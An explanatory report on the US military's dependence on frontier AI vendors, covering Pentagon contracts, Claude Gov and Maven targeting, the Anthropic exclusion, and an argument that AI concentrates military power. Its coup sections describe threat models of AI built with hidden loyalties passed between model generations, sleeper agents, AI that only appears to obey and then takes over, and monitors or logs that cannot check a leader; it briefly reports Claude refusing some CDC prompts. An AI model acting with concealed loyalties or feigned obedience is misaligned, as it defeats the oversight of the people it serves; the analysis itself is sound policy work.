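# Military dependence on AI companies: who gains control, and whether safeguards last

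## How the US military buys and uses frontier AI, and the argument in outline

Military dependence on AI companies is the reliance of armed forces on AI models that private firms build, own and update. The United States is the clearest case. Its defense and intelligence agencies have used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, since 2024. Staff at the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, now use them to fill in travel forms and to help choose bombing targets.

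Some critics fear that a few executives and officials will control military force that once needed the cooperation of many people, and that the promises meant to restrain them will not hold. Others object that a private firm should not restrict how an elected government lawfully uses a product the government has bought. Both complaints depend on practical details of how the AI is supplied and what the contracts say.

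### From the chip to the military user

A model reaches a military user through several companies. Nvidia and a few others design the processors. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle install those processors in data centers and rent out the computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few rivals train the models, and Google also runs its own cloud. In this report, a vendor is any company that supplies a government with AI models or the computing power they run on.

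Military users often get access to a vendor's model through an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into its own military system. The most prominent integrator is Palantir, a data-analysis company. Its Artificial Intelligence Platform connects another firm's language model to a customer's data and tools. An intelligence officer using Palantir's interface may rely on a model every day without dealing with the company that made it.

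Anthropic supplied its model Claude this way. Scientific American reported that Anthropic made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for data up to the "secret" level. According to public accounts, it was the first large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text to read and produce language) used inside classified systems. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of versions for national-security customers, also through partners' platforms. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses.

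### What changes on a classified network

A classified network is a government computer network for secret material, cut off from the public internet. Once the military puts a model on one, it has fewer alternatives to that model, and the vendor can no longer watch what the model does.

The military has few alternatives because new models are hard to integrate with classified networks. Palantir's commercial customers can choose a model for each task from a catalog. The choice on classified networks is far narrower, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, and for a time Claude was the only frontier model there. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said he could not simply turn on a few other models, because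 these protected systems take a lot of work to integrate with.

Installing a different model is only part of the work of replacing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that the installation is simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, also considered the security reviews, the separate integrations, and what users have learned by trial and error about where Claude goes wrong. She said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes months.

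The vendor's loss of visibility into how its model is used is unusually well documented because it became an issue in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and customers accept a usage policy, which is the vendor's rules on what its models may be used for.

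These layers are weaker on Claude Gov. Training is part of the model, so it remains wherever the model is deployed. But the monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt; it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The court found it undisputed that the usage policy for military work is "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The company also cannot directly see how the department uses the model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told an appeals court in April that it has no "kill switch" after deployment, and that the Pentagon can test a model beforehand. The government at first assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access, but later backed away from that claim. This evidence covers only one vendor, and other companies may have negotiated more or less access.

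### The July 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to four model developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the department may spend under the agreement. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task in several steps and uses other software to do it.

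The announcement gave few specifics. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, gave many more. It draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

Under the agreements, the companies were to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making. According to The Intercept, these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the department's classified networks.

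The companies also agreed to exchange information with the department. The department could give them test datasets, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated situation.

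The four companies would also forecast the risks of their own upcoming products. The department reasons that developers are the first to know what the next models will do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. Both have a point, since the companies that know most about the next models also sell them.

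Later versions of the contracts list additional deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated February 27, 2026, covers the company's move onto classified networks. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, helping government staff install and use the company's system. OpenAI can post them to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or of a particular kind. The amendment's section headed "System Oversight" is entirely redacted.

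The released papers for Google and xAI have no such oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which might include one. OpenAI and the department both said that two other documents, about how often OpenAI's model may refuse a request, were drafts released in error. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, concluded that the labs are much more closely involved in military AI development than outsiders had understood. The papers support her conclusion about what the companies agreed to do, but contain much less evidence of what they then did.

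Anthropic signed no such follow-up agreement. It would not accept "any lawful use", contract language that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's usage policy says. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. A district court struck down the designation in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld a parallel exclusion in September (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). In November the government was opposing Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

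### GenAI.mil

Most staff encounter frontier models through GenAI.mil, an internal web portal that opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It handles sensitive but unclassified material, in a computing environment the department calls Impact Level 5.

The department had just 80,000 AI users in December, Michael said in remarks that DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users at the start of May, by the official count, and 1.5 million by the time of that report. On August 31 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), which then had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026). By late September the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one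 week*).

These are the department's own numbers, and they do not all measure the same thing. The May figure covers everyone who had ever used the portal, while the September figure covers a single week, which makes it more impressive. Neither figure shows that the military has moved from trials to adoption, where its routine work relies on a model, because someone who asks Gemini to tidy up an email counts as a user.

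In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, describes how his team worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell and built an AI agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A unit that plans its week around the 15-hour version would struggle to go back. But this is one task, and the figure comes from the head of the team that built the agent.

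### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early coverage, such as Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, lists seven because Oracle joined a few hours later. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold secret data, and Impact Level 7 networks, a not quite official label for the most highly classified systems. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

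The list spans the supply chain. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have their own frontier models, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services signed as infrastructure companies, and Nvidia makes the chips. Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a public model. Michael presented the variety as a lesson learned. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes an interview in which he called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

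An agreement does not mean that a working system exists yet. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still settling details on the day of the announcement. The department did not say when the models would be available or what it would pay. The terms are not public. In July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had given Congress no details beyond the lawful-use wording. She requested the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the wording was the same for each company.

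Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said that choosing a vendor now takes days instead of months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. He credited online marketplaces and "other transaction agreements", which are US contracts that fall outside the standard procurement rules and let the parties negotiate most of the terms.

### Maven Smart System and the Iran campaign

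The most consequential known use of a frontier model is in the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to sort through drone video with software. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and is still the integrator.

Maven puts many sources of intelligence on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures or drone video and draw a yellow box around each. A user selects one, and the software uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user then orders the strike and follows the result on the same screen. Stanley said this work used to take eight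 or nine systems, with people carrying information from one to the next.

Language models came later, through Palantir's platform. They let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. One unnamed official credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but those figures are hard to check. Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide a more concrete comparison. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000.

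Maven is well past the trial stage. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a program of record, with a standing place in the Pentagon's budget. Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts since October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. NATO and Ukraine also use Maven, and Poland is buying it, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*.

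The US air and missile campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, one day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Claude was still part of Maven at the time. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

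Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could ask Maven and Claude, working together, for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder, summarizing the Post and the Guardian, adds that the system supplied exact coordinates, recommended weapons taking stockpiles into account, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

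These accounts treat Maven and Claude as one system, so it is hard to tell how much of the work Claude did. Kahn described Claude as a layer on top of existing software with no connection to anything that fires. That is very different from an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, but Klare cites analysts who worry that at this pace the review becomes a formality.

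On the first day a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. It is unclear whether AI played any part. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause, and a preliminary military assessment pointed to outdated maps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether his company's tools had been used in the strike.

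### The argument in five premises

The argument about power takes this way of buying and using AI as its starting point. It has five premises.

1. **Militaries come to depend on a few vendors.** Dependence is the loss a buyer would suffer if a supplier withdrew or changed its terms before a replacement was ready. That loss grows as staff build more of their work around a particular model.

2. **Automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation the use of force requires.** Work that once took thousands of analysts and planners, any of whom could object or drag their feet, passes to a small team with software. Concentration of power means a fall in the number of people whose cooperation is needed to use force or govern.

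3. **Control passes to vendor leaders, executive officials or both.** Vendor leaders gain it if they can withhold the model or change how it behaves. Officials gain it if they can direct the model as they like, without the vendor's consent and without the staff it replaced.

4. **The limits on that control are mostly promises.** They include usage policies, contract clauses and a vendor's red lines, the uses it says it will not allow under any contract. The people who made these commitments can usually revise them.

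5. **After adoption, the incentives to loosen those promises grow.** By then the vendor has more revenue at stake, and the military has more work that a restriction could interrupt. The result is erosion: the safeguard weakens because someone amends it, reinterprets it, stops enforcing it or removes it.

The conclusion is that the limits on military AI will weaken as the power they restrain grows, unless someone outside the deal, such as a court or a legislature, can enforce them.

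## What it means for military power to be concentrated

In the second premise, power is more concentrated when a leader needs fewer people's cooperation to use force or govern. A person counts only if the action would fail or stall without them, so a thousand analysts whom a commander could replace within hours do not each act as a check on the commander.

Military power is more concentrated, in this sense, when fewer people have to cooperate to use it. This differs from military strength. A navy that doubles its ships and crews gets stronger, but its admirals then depend on more people. Concentration also differs from market share. One company could supply every model the Pentagon uses while a strike still required the cooperation of hundreds of officers, and a president could buy from ten companies and command the resulting weapons alone. Ordinary civilian command doesn't count as concentration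 either. The US president already sits at the top of the chain of command, but that authority is limited in practice partly because other people have to carry out the orders.

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would seize power, leaving no human leader in control. A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover if the leader relied on AI that only appeared to obey, and then lost power to it.

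### Three ways to do without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, works out the premise in detail. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Anyone staging a coup today has to win over soldiers, and in mature democracies soldiers rarely go along, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. The paper then examines what happens once AI can do all these people's jobs better than the best human experts.

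Military power could become concentrated through AI that openly obeys a single leader. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was plotting a coup when the army bought the system. A head of state who formally commands the military has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and in a crisis few people want to delay deployment over a conflict that sounds theoretical. This route requires AI that can do a soldier's physical and mental work unaided, and an army that has deployed it widely.

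Power could be concentrated in the same way in civilian government. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. According to Forethought, cheap AI labor would let a president enforce the law selectively against opponents, while replacing the employees who might have refused or told the press.

An AI with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the army but secretly serves someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. The executive would first replace the company's engineers with AI that follows his instructions, then have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until one of them ran military hardware. For this to work, the AI must hide its loyalty from skilled auditors, and AI must do so much of the research that no human colleague notices. In April 2025, "AI-Enabled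 Coups" argued that neither condition held. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a behavior until something triggers it, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

The last route is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking, strategy or persuasion. They might secretly build a drone force, which could work even if the army had no AI, or hack the army's existing autonomous weapons. They might also use the AI's advice to win elections and dismantle checks on their power. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, because the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead, and because a government might merge the developers into one project. Inside a company, executives who no longer need human researchers could keep the best models to themselves.

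According to the paper, all three routes depend on AI much more advanced than anything that existed in April 2025. Part of that gap has since closed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including the company's own AI. Programming is only part of AI research, but it used to require many people who could have noticed something odd in the code.

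### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that autocrats today need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those humans will be. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. A handful of people could then run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In March he imagined a single leader controlling 10 million drones, Business Today (2026) reported.

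Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and then AI companies. He admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" to name AI companies as the head of one, but pointed out that they own large data centers, know best how to use their models and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people. He gave the example of a company brainwashing its users. Zvi Mowshowitz called the low ranking of AI companies "curious" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. It is odd given that the hidden-loyalty route would most likely involve a company's chief executive.

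Amodei opposes only some of the military uses that would reduce the headcount. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people. He finds autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, because democracies could legitimately use them to defend themselves. Critics including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the rules, but readers can check the argument about headcount without trusting Amodei.

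### One unlawful order

Suppose a leader gives an unlawful order that 100 people must carry out, and each has a 3% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5%. If software takes over most of the work and only five people are still needed, each as likely to refuse as before, the chance that nobody refuses rises to about 86%.

The 3% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that a single refusal stops the order. In practice, the commander can often find someone else. If it took ten refusals to stop the operation, the group of 100 would stop it about once in 1,000 attempts. The single-person assumption fits leaks better, since one person who talks to a journalist or a member of Congress may be enough.

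A bigger problem is the assumption that people decide independently. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* studies 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. An officer has a reason to go along with plotters who seem likely to win and to resist those who seem likely to lose. Singh found that success was strongly correlated with the plotters' ability to appear in control and make their victory look inevitable.

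A crude change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that half the time the leader convinces everyone that resistance is pointless, and nobody refuses. The other half of the time he fails, and each person has a 6% chance of refusing. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 3%, but the chance that all 100 people comply rises from 5% to about 50%. For five people, it rises only slightly, to 87%. The larger group is still the better check, but by a much smaller margin. If everyone copied the first person to decide, 100 people would be no better than one.

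Past coups also show that very few people may need to take an active part. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But the plotters needed a much larger number of people to do nothing, so any count of the people whose cooperation matters has to include them.

AI could influence that second group without replacing anyone in it. If officers came to rely on a single AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could make victory look inevitable by having every copy advise them to support the coup at the same moment.

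The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* disputes Singh's account, arguing that in one of his own examples loyalty seems to have mattered more than coordination and messaging. To the extent that loyalty decides coups, soldiers are less likely to follow the crowd, and having many of them is a better safeguard than Singh's theory suggests.

### If the AI itself refuses

The calculation so far assumes that the software obeys every order from the remaining five people. A developer could instead train the model to refuse unlawful orders, as Forethought recommends. A model that refused such an order 95% of the time would do as well as the 100 independent soldiers, without the career risk that might deter a soldier from refusing.

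However, copies of one model do not provide independent judgments. If a leader finds a legal justification that one drone's model accepts, thousands of drones running the same model will probably accept it too. Similarly, Amodei argues that if some AI systems are used to restrain others, they may fail in the same way at the same time because their developers share training methods. A leader with enough computing power could also search for the justification in advance by testing different wordings on a private copy of the model, whereas a general cannot test an illegal order on his colonels this way.

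It is also hard to say which orders the model should refuse. Forethought considers three ways to handle unclear cases, and finds a danger in each:

- The model could follow what the author of the rule intended, but that gives the author far too much power, especially if the intention is not apparent to anyone else.
- It could defer to a committee, much as people defer to courts, but a committee that every military system obeyed could stage a coup of its own.
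- It could interpret the text for itself, but then someone may find a loophole that no human officer would have taken seriously.

The three authors end up recommending a huge amount of testing on strange and controversial cases, which seems sensible but leaves the choice open.

Armed forces may not want a model that ever refuses instructions. When Forethought published its report, military AI systems were built only to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Refusals have already come up in procurement, in the draft documents about OpenAI's model. A military that dislikes a model's refusals can ask for a version that refuses less. Replacing a hundred officers who refuse orders is harder, because they have to be removed one at a time and others will see it happen. Training a model to refuse therefore helps restrain a leader only if that leader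 cannot have it retrained.

### How far the replacement has gone

The number of people involved has fallen most clearly in targeting, as the Army's exercises with Maven showed. But choosing targets is one stage of a strike, and other people still have to prepare and launch the weapons.

The military may next need fewer people to operate unmanned vehicles. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, opened a competition worth up to $100 million for software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of these vehicles. Commanders would state the effects, limits and timing they want in plain language, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* explains. The department tests whether each entry reduces the operator's workload, which is a normal engineering aim but also a direct attempt to reduce how many people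 a commander needs. US policy does not require a human in the loop for every use of an autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) points out.

Elsewhere the Army is adding people. An October 1 order requires it to put drone and robotics specialists in all applicable units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The order also sets a fiscal 2028 deadline for buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous systems, including artillery, combat vehicles and minefield-clearing equipment. New jobs for drone operators don't rule out a later fall in total personnel, but they show that the Army still expects to need many people.

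The largest organizational change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, is still a plan. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, and it would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a November 30 memo gives the Pentagon until January 7 to send the president its choice of commander and sets October 1, 2027 for initial operations. The article also reports that if Congress passes no legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

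It is not entirely clear how much the command needs from Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorization by statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that an existing law lets the president create one, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. In December, support in Congress looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

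The funding is also uncertain. The 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body behind much of the drone effort, which is a bit under 4% of the $1.5 trillion President Trump wants for defense. According to Newsinfo.ru's Russian-language report *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, the money depends on a separate budget bill that by December appeared to have hit a dead end. Even if approved, the sum would be a poor guide to how many people the drones replace, because the word "drone", as Mark Cancian of CSIS notes, covers both a $500 quadcopter and a $150 million surveillance aircraft.

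Putting drones under a single headquarters does not by itself concentrate military power in the sense used here. The Pentagon says the services will keep key roles in building and running their forces, and a four-star command has a large staff. The arrangement would be more worrying if the one-operator software worked well and the command used it to replace most of the officers between its commander and the weapons.

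### Soldiers obey, software keeps records, rivals automate

Skeptics can object that the premise gives human soldiers too much credit, since they often obey terrible orders. The calculation partly supports this. If each person has a 0.1% chance of refusing, 100 people all comply about 90% of the time and five people 99.5% of the time, so removing 95 of them makes little difference. At 10%, the 100 almost never all comply, while the five still do 59% of the time. Headcount matters most when each person is fairly unlikely to refuse but not almost certain to obey.

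The realistic figure depends on the order. Nearly all soldiers may obey an order to strike a doubtful target abroad, but fewer may obey one to arrest their own country's legislature. The premise is therefore much stronger for coups than for ordinary unlawful strikes.

Automation may also leave better evidence. Software can log who gave an instruction, what data the system used and when someone approved the result, whereas frightened people may remember very little. This is a good objection when the abuse is small enough that investigators still have their jobs afterward. Forethought itself wants AI developers to keep logs and review them for patterns that no single session would show. But a log restrains a leader only if someone he doesn't control can read it, and after a successful coup, the people who took power would control the logs. Anthropic already cannot read even the risk scores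 that Claude Gov records.

Another argument for military automation is that rivals will automate regardless of what the United States does. In January the Chinese military demonstrated one operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones, according to DroneXL (2026). In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. An army that insisted on a human crew for every machine could lose to one that did not, and Davidson et al. expect such competition to push armed forces toward automation.

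That is a strong case for buying drones but a weaker one for letting one person command all of them. An army could require several officers to approve the start of an operation and still let the drones react at full speed once it began. Joint approval would cause some delay, perhaps too much in a surprise attack, but most unlawful orders that a country has to fear from its own leaders are not responses to surprise attacks.

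### Putting people back, and whether they would stay

Forethought proposes two ways to make military force depend on many people again. An army could keep its existing hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let the weapons act as one force but require several people to approve their orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving any human insurrection at home to human troops. It also wants a hard-coded off switch that works even if the AI does not behave as intended.

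They also propose that companies train models to follow the law and to refuse to help plant hidden loyalties. Outside auditors would get access to the models' internal workings and training data, and security would have to protect against even a company's own senior executives. Employees, auditors and legislators from more than one party would have access to the strongest strategic AI, so that no small group had it alone. Military systems would use AI from several independent developers, and any single national AI project would answer to Congress and the courts as well as the president.

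The authors are unsure which rules would work best. They accept that overly cautious rules would make AI less useful and so easier to abolish, and they see a real risk that a powerful leader would remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power.

They think the effort is worthwhile anyway, for several reasons. Many leaders may be opportunists who would never plan a coup but might take an easy chance, so it helps to prevent such chances. This is probably their best argument, because it holds even if the safeguards would not survive a determined attack. Other powerful people also have an interest in defending the rules, since none of them can be sure who would end up in charge without the rules.

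Forethought also expected some safeguards to last because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. That expectation has held up less well, because in 2026 the Department of Defense did not need to change Anthropic's terms. It could exclude the company and turn to others.

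## How a vendor can gain control over a military

The Department of Defense also tested the argument's first premise, that militaries come to depend on a few vendors, when it excluded Anthropic. Removing Claude took about seven months, a month longer than planned, and American forces were using the model in a war at the time. Nobody has shown that Anthropic gained control over any operation during those months. A military can apparently depend on a company that has no say in what the military does, so the claim that control passes to vendors needs separate evidence.

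### Withholding a service and directing its use

A buyer's dependence on a supplier varies with how much work would stop, and for how long, if the supplier left. The length of the stoppage depends partly on how much notice the supplier gives. If a replacement takes seven months to install, a buyer with six months' notice goes without the product for one month, while a buyer with no notice goes without it for seven.

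Replaceability is the buyer's ability to keep operating with a substitute. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a military should be able to swap one model for another, or run in a reduced fallback mode, without losing its rules, its records or human authority over decisions. A military can fail this standard even when a new model is easy to install, if its staff have built too much around the old one.

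A supplier with a dependent customer has the power to withhold its product. This differs from the power to direct, which means deciding which jobs the product does or how it does them. An electricity company can black out a naval base, but it can't directly choose which ships sail. It could try to influence that choice by offering to restore electricity if a certain ship stays in port, but this would work only if the base had no generator and believed the company would go through with it.

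Anthropic's threat to leave was more believable than most suppliers' would be. Its 2025 agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the company was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, about 10,000 times the agreement's maximum value. But the government could threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue than the contract by pressing other contractors to drop the company.

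### The six elements of decision sovereignty

Wei and Shu use "decision sovereignty" to mean a state's control over six elements of any decision that AI supports. They don't score a real system on these elements, but court records and press accounts contain enough information to attempt a rough score for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that national-security customers used.

| Element | What the state should decide | Claude Gov before the dispute |
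|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which AI outputs may inform which operations | The department decided, within Anthropic's usage policy |
| Routing | Which model or person handles a task, and what the fallback is | The department had little to decide while Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks |
| Version | When to adopt, keep or go back to a version of the model | The department tested and approved each new model |
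| Constraint | What the model refuses, and when a case goes to a person | Anthropic had a large say, through training and its usage policy |
| Audit | What records exist of how an output came about | Anthropic could not see the prompts, and the department could not see inside the model |
| Action | Who gives final approval, above all for lethal force | Military officers decided |

By this count, the department mainly lacked a second model and full control over refusals. Anthropic had made concessions on refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that its military usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

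The paper's most useful idea is that a human can approve every action and still not be in control. An officer who approves each strike but chooses from a model-generated list can authorize only the options on it. If the vendor's training determines which options appear, the vendor has gained some of the officer's authority.

The paper is conceptual. It reports no experiment and gives no evidence of how often suppliers use the influence it describes. The inner workings of its proposed design, the "Energetic Paradigm", are secret, and Shu is affiliated with an institute named after that design. The paper is best read as a checklist from people with an approach to promote.

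### Five routes of supplier influence

The most direct route is what Wei and Shu call "policy injection", in which the supplier writes limits into the model's behavior or the terms of service. In February 2026 a senior official complained to Axios that the Pentagon could not work with a model that might unexpectedly block some applications (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). According to a court declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

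A vendor would clearly be directing a military if a commander had to phone the company for permission during an attack. But the district court described the proposal as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. The refusals that the government documented occurred at a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

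"Version drift" happens when an update changes what a model recommends, gets wrong or refuses. A targeting team might know from experience which of Claude's answers to double-check, then receive a new version that makes different mistakes. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, raised a similar worry with Scientific American, that after the switch to other vendors' models, people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made new ones.

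"Withdrawal leverage" is the bargaining power a supplier gets from being able to suspend, delay or reprice its service. The Maven targeting system shows how a supplier could gain it. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven used prompts and workflows its developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to remove Claude. Palantir would have faced the same work, probably with less warning, if Anthropic had withdrawn its service.

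Under "audit asymmetry", the buyer can't determine why the model left something out. For example, an analyst might ask for every report on a building and not get the one that mentions a clinic. The model may have failed to find it, classified it as irrelevant or excluded it because of its training. On a classified network, the vendor can't find the reason alone either, because it doesn't see the analyst's request.

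The last route, "normative drift through convenience", is the slowest. Staff and procurement teams adjust their idea of good work to what the tool does well. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who requires staff to run a product through AI at least once before bringing it to the office. The rule favors no vendor, but if everyone in the office uses the same model, they will start to see its way of writing a brief as the proper way.

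Wei and Shu point out that a vendor can gain this control without bad intent. How much control it gains depends on what the vendor can still do once the military has the model.

### The testimony that there was no off switch

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model after it is deployed on the department's systems. The model doesn't learn from use or degrade by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it the way a software company patches a program. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.

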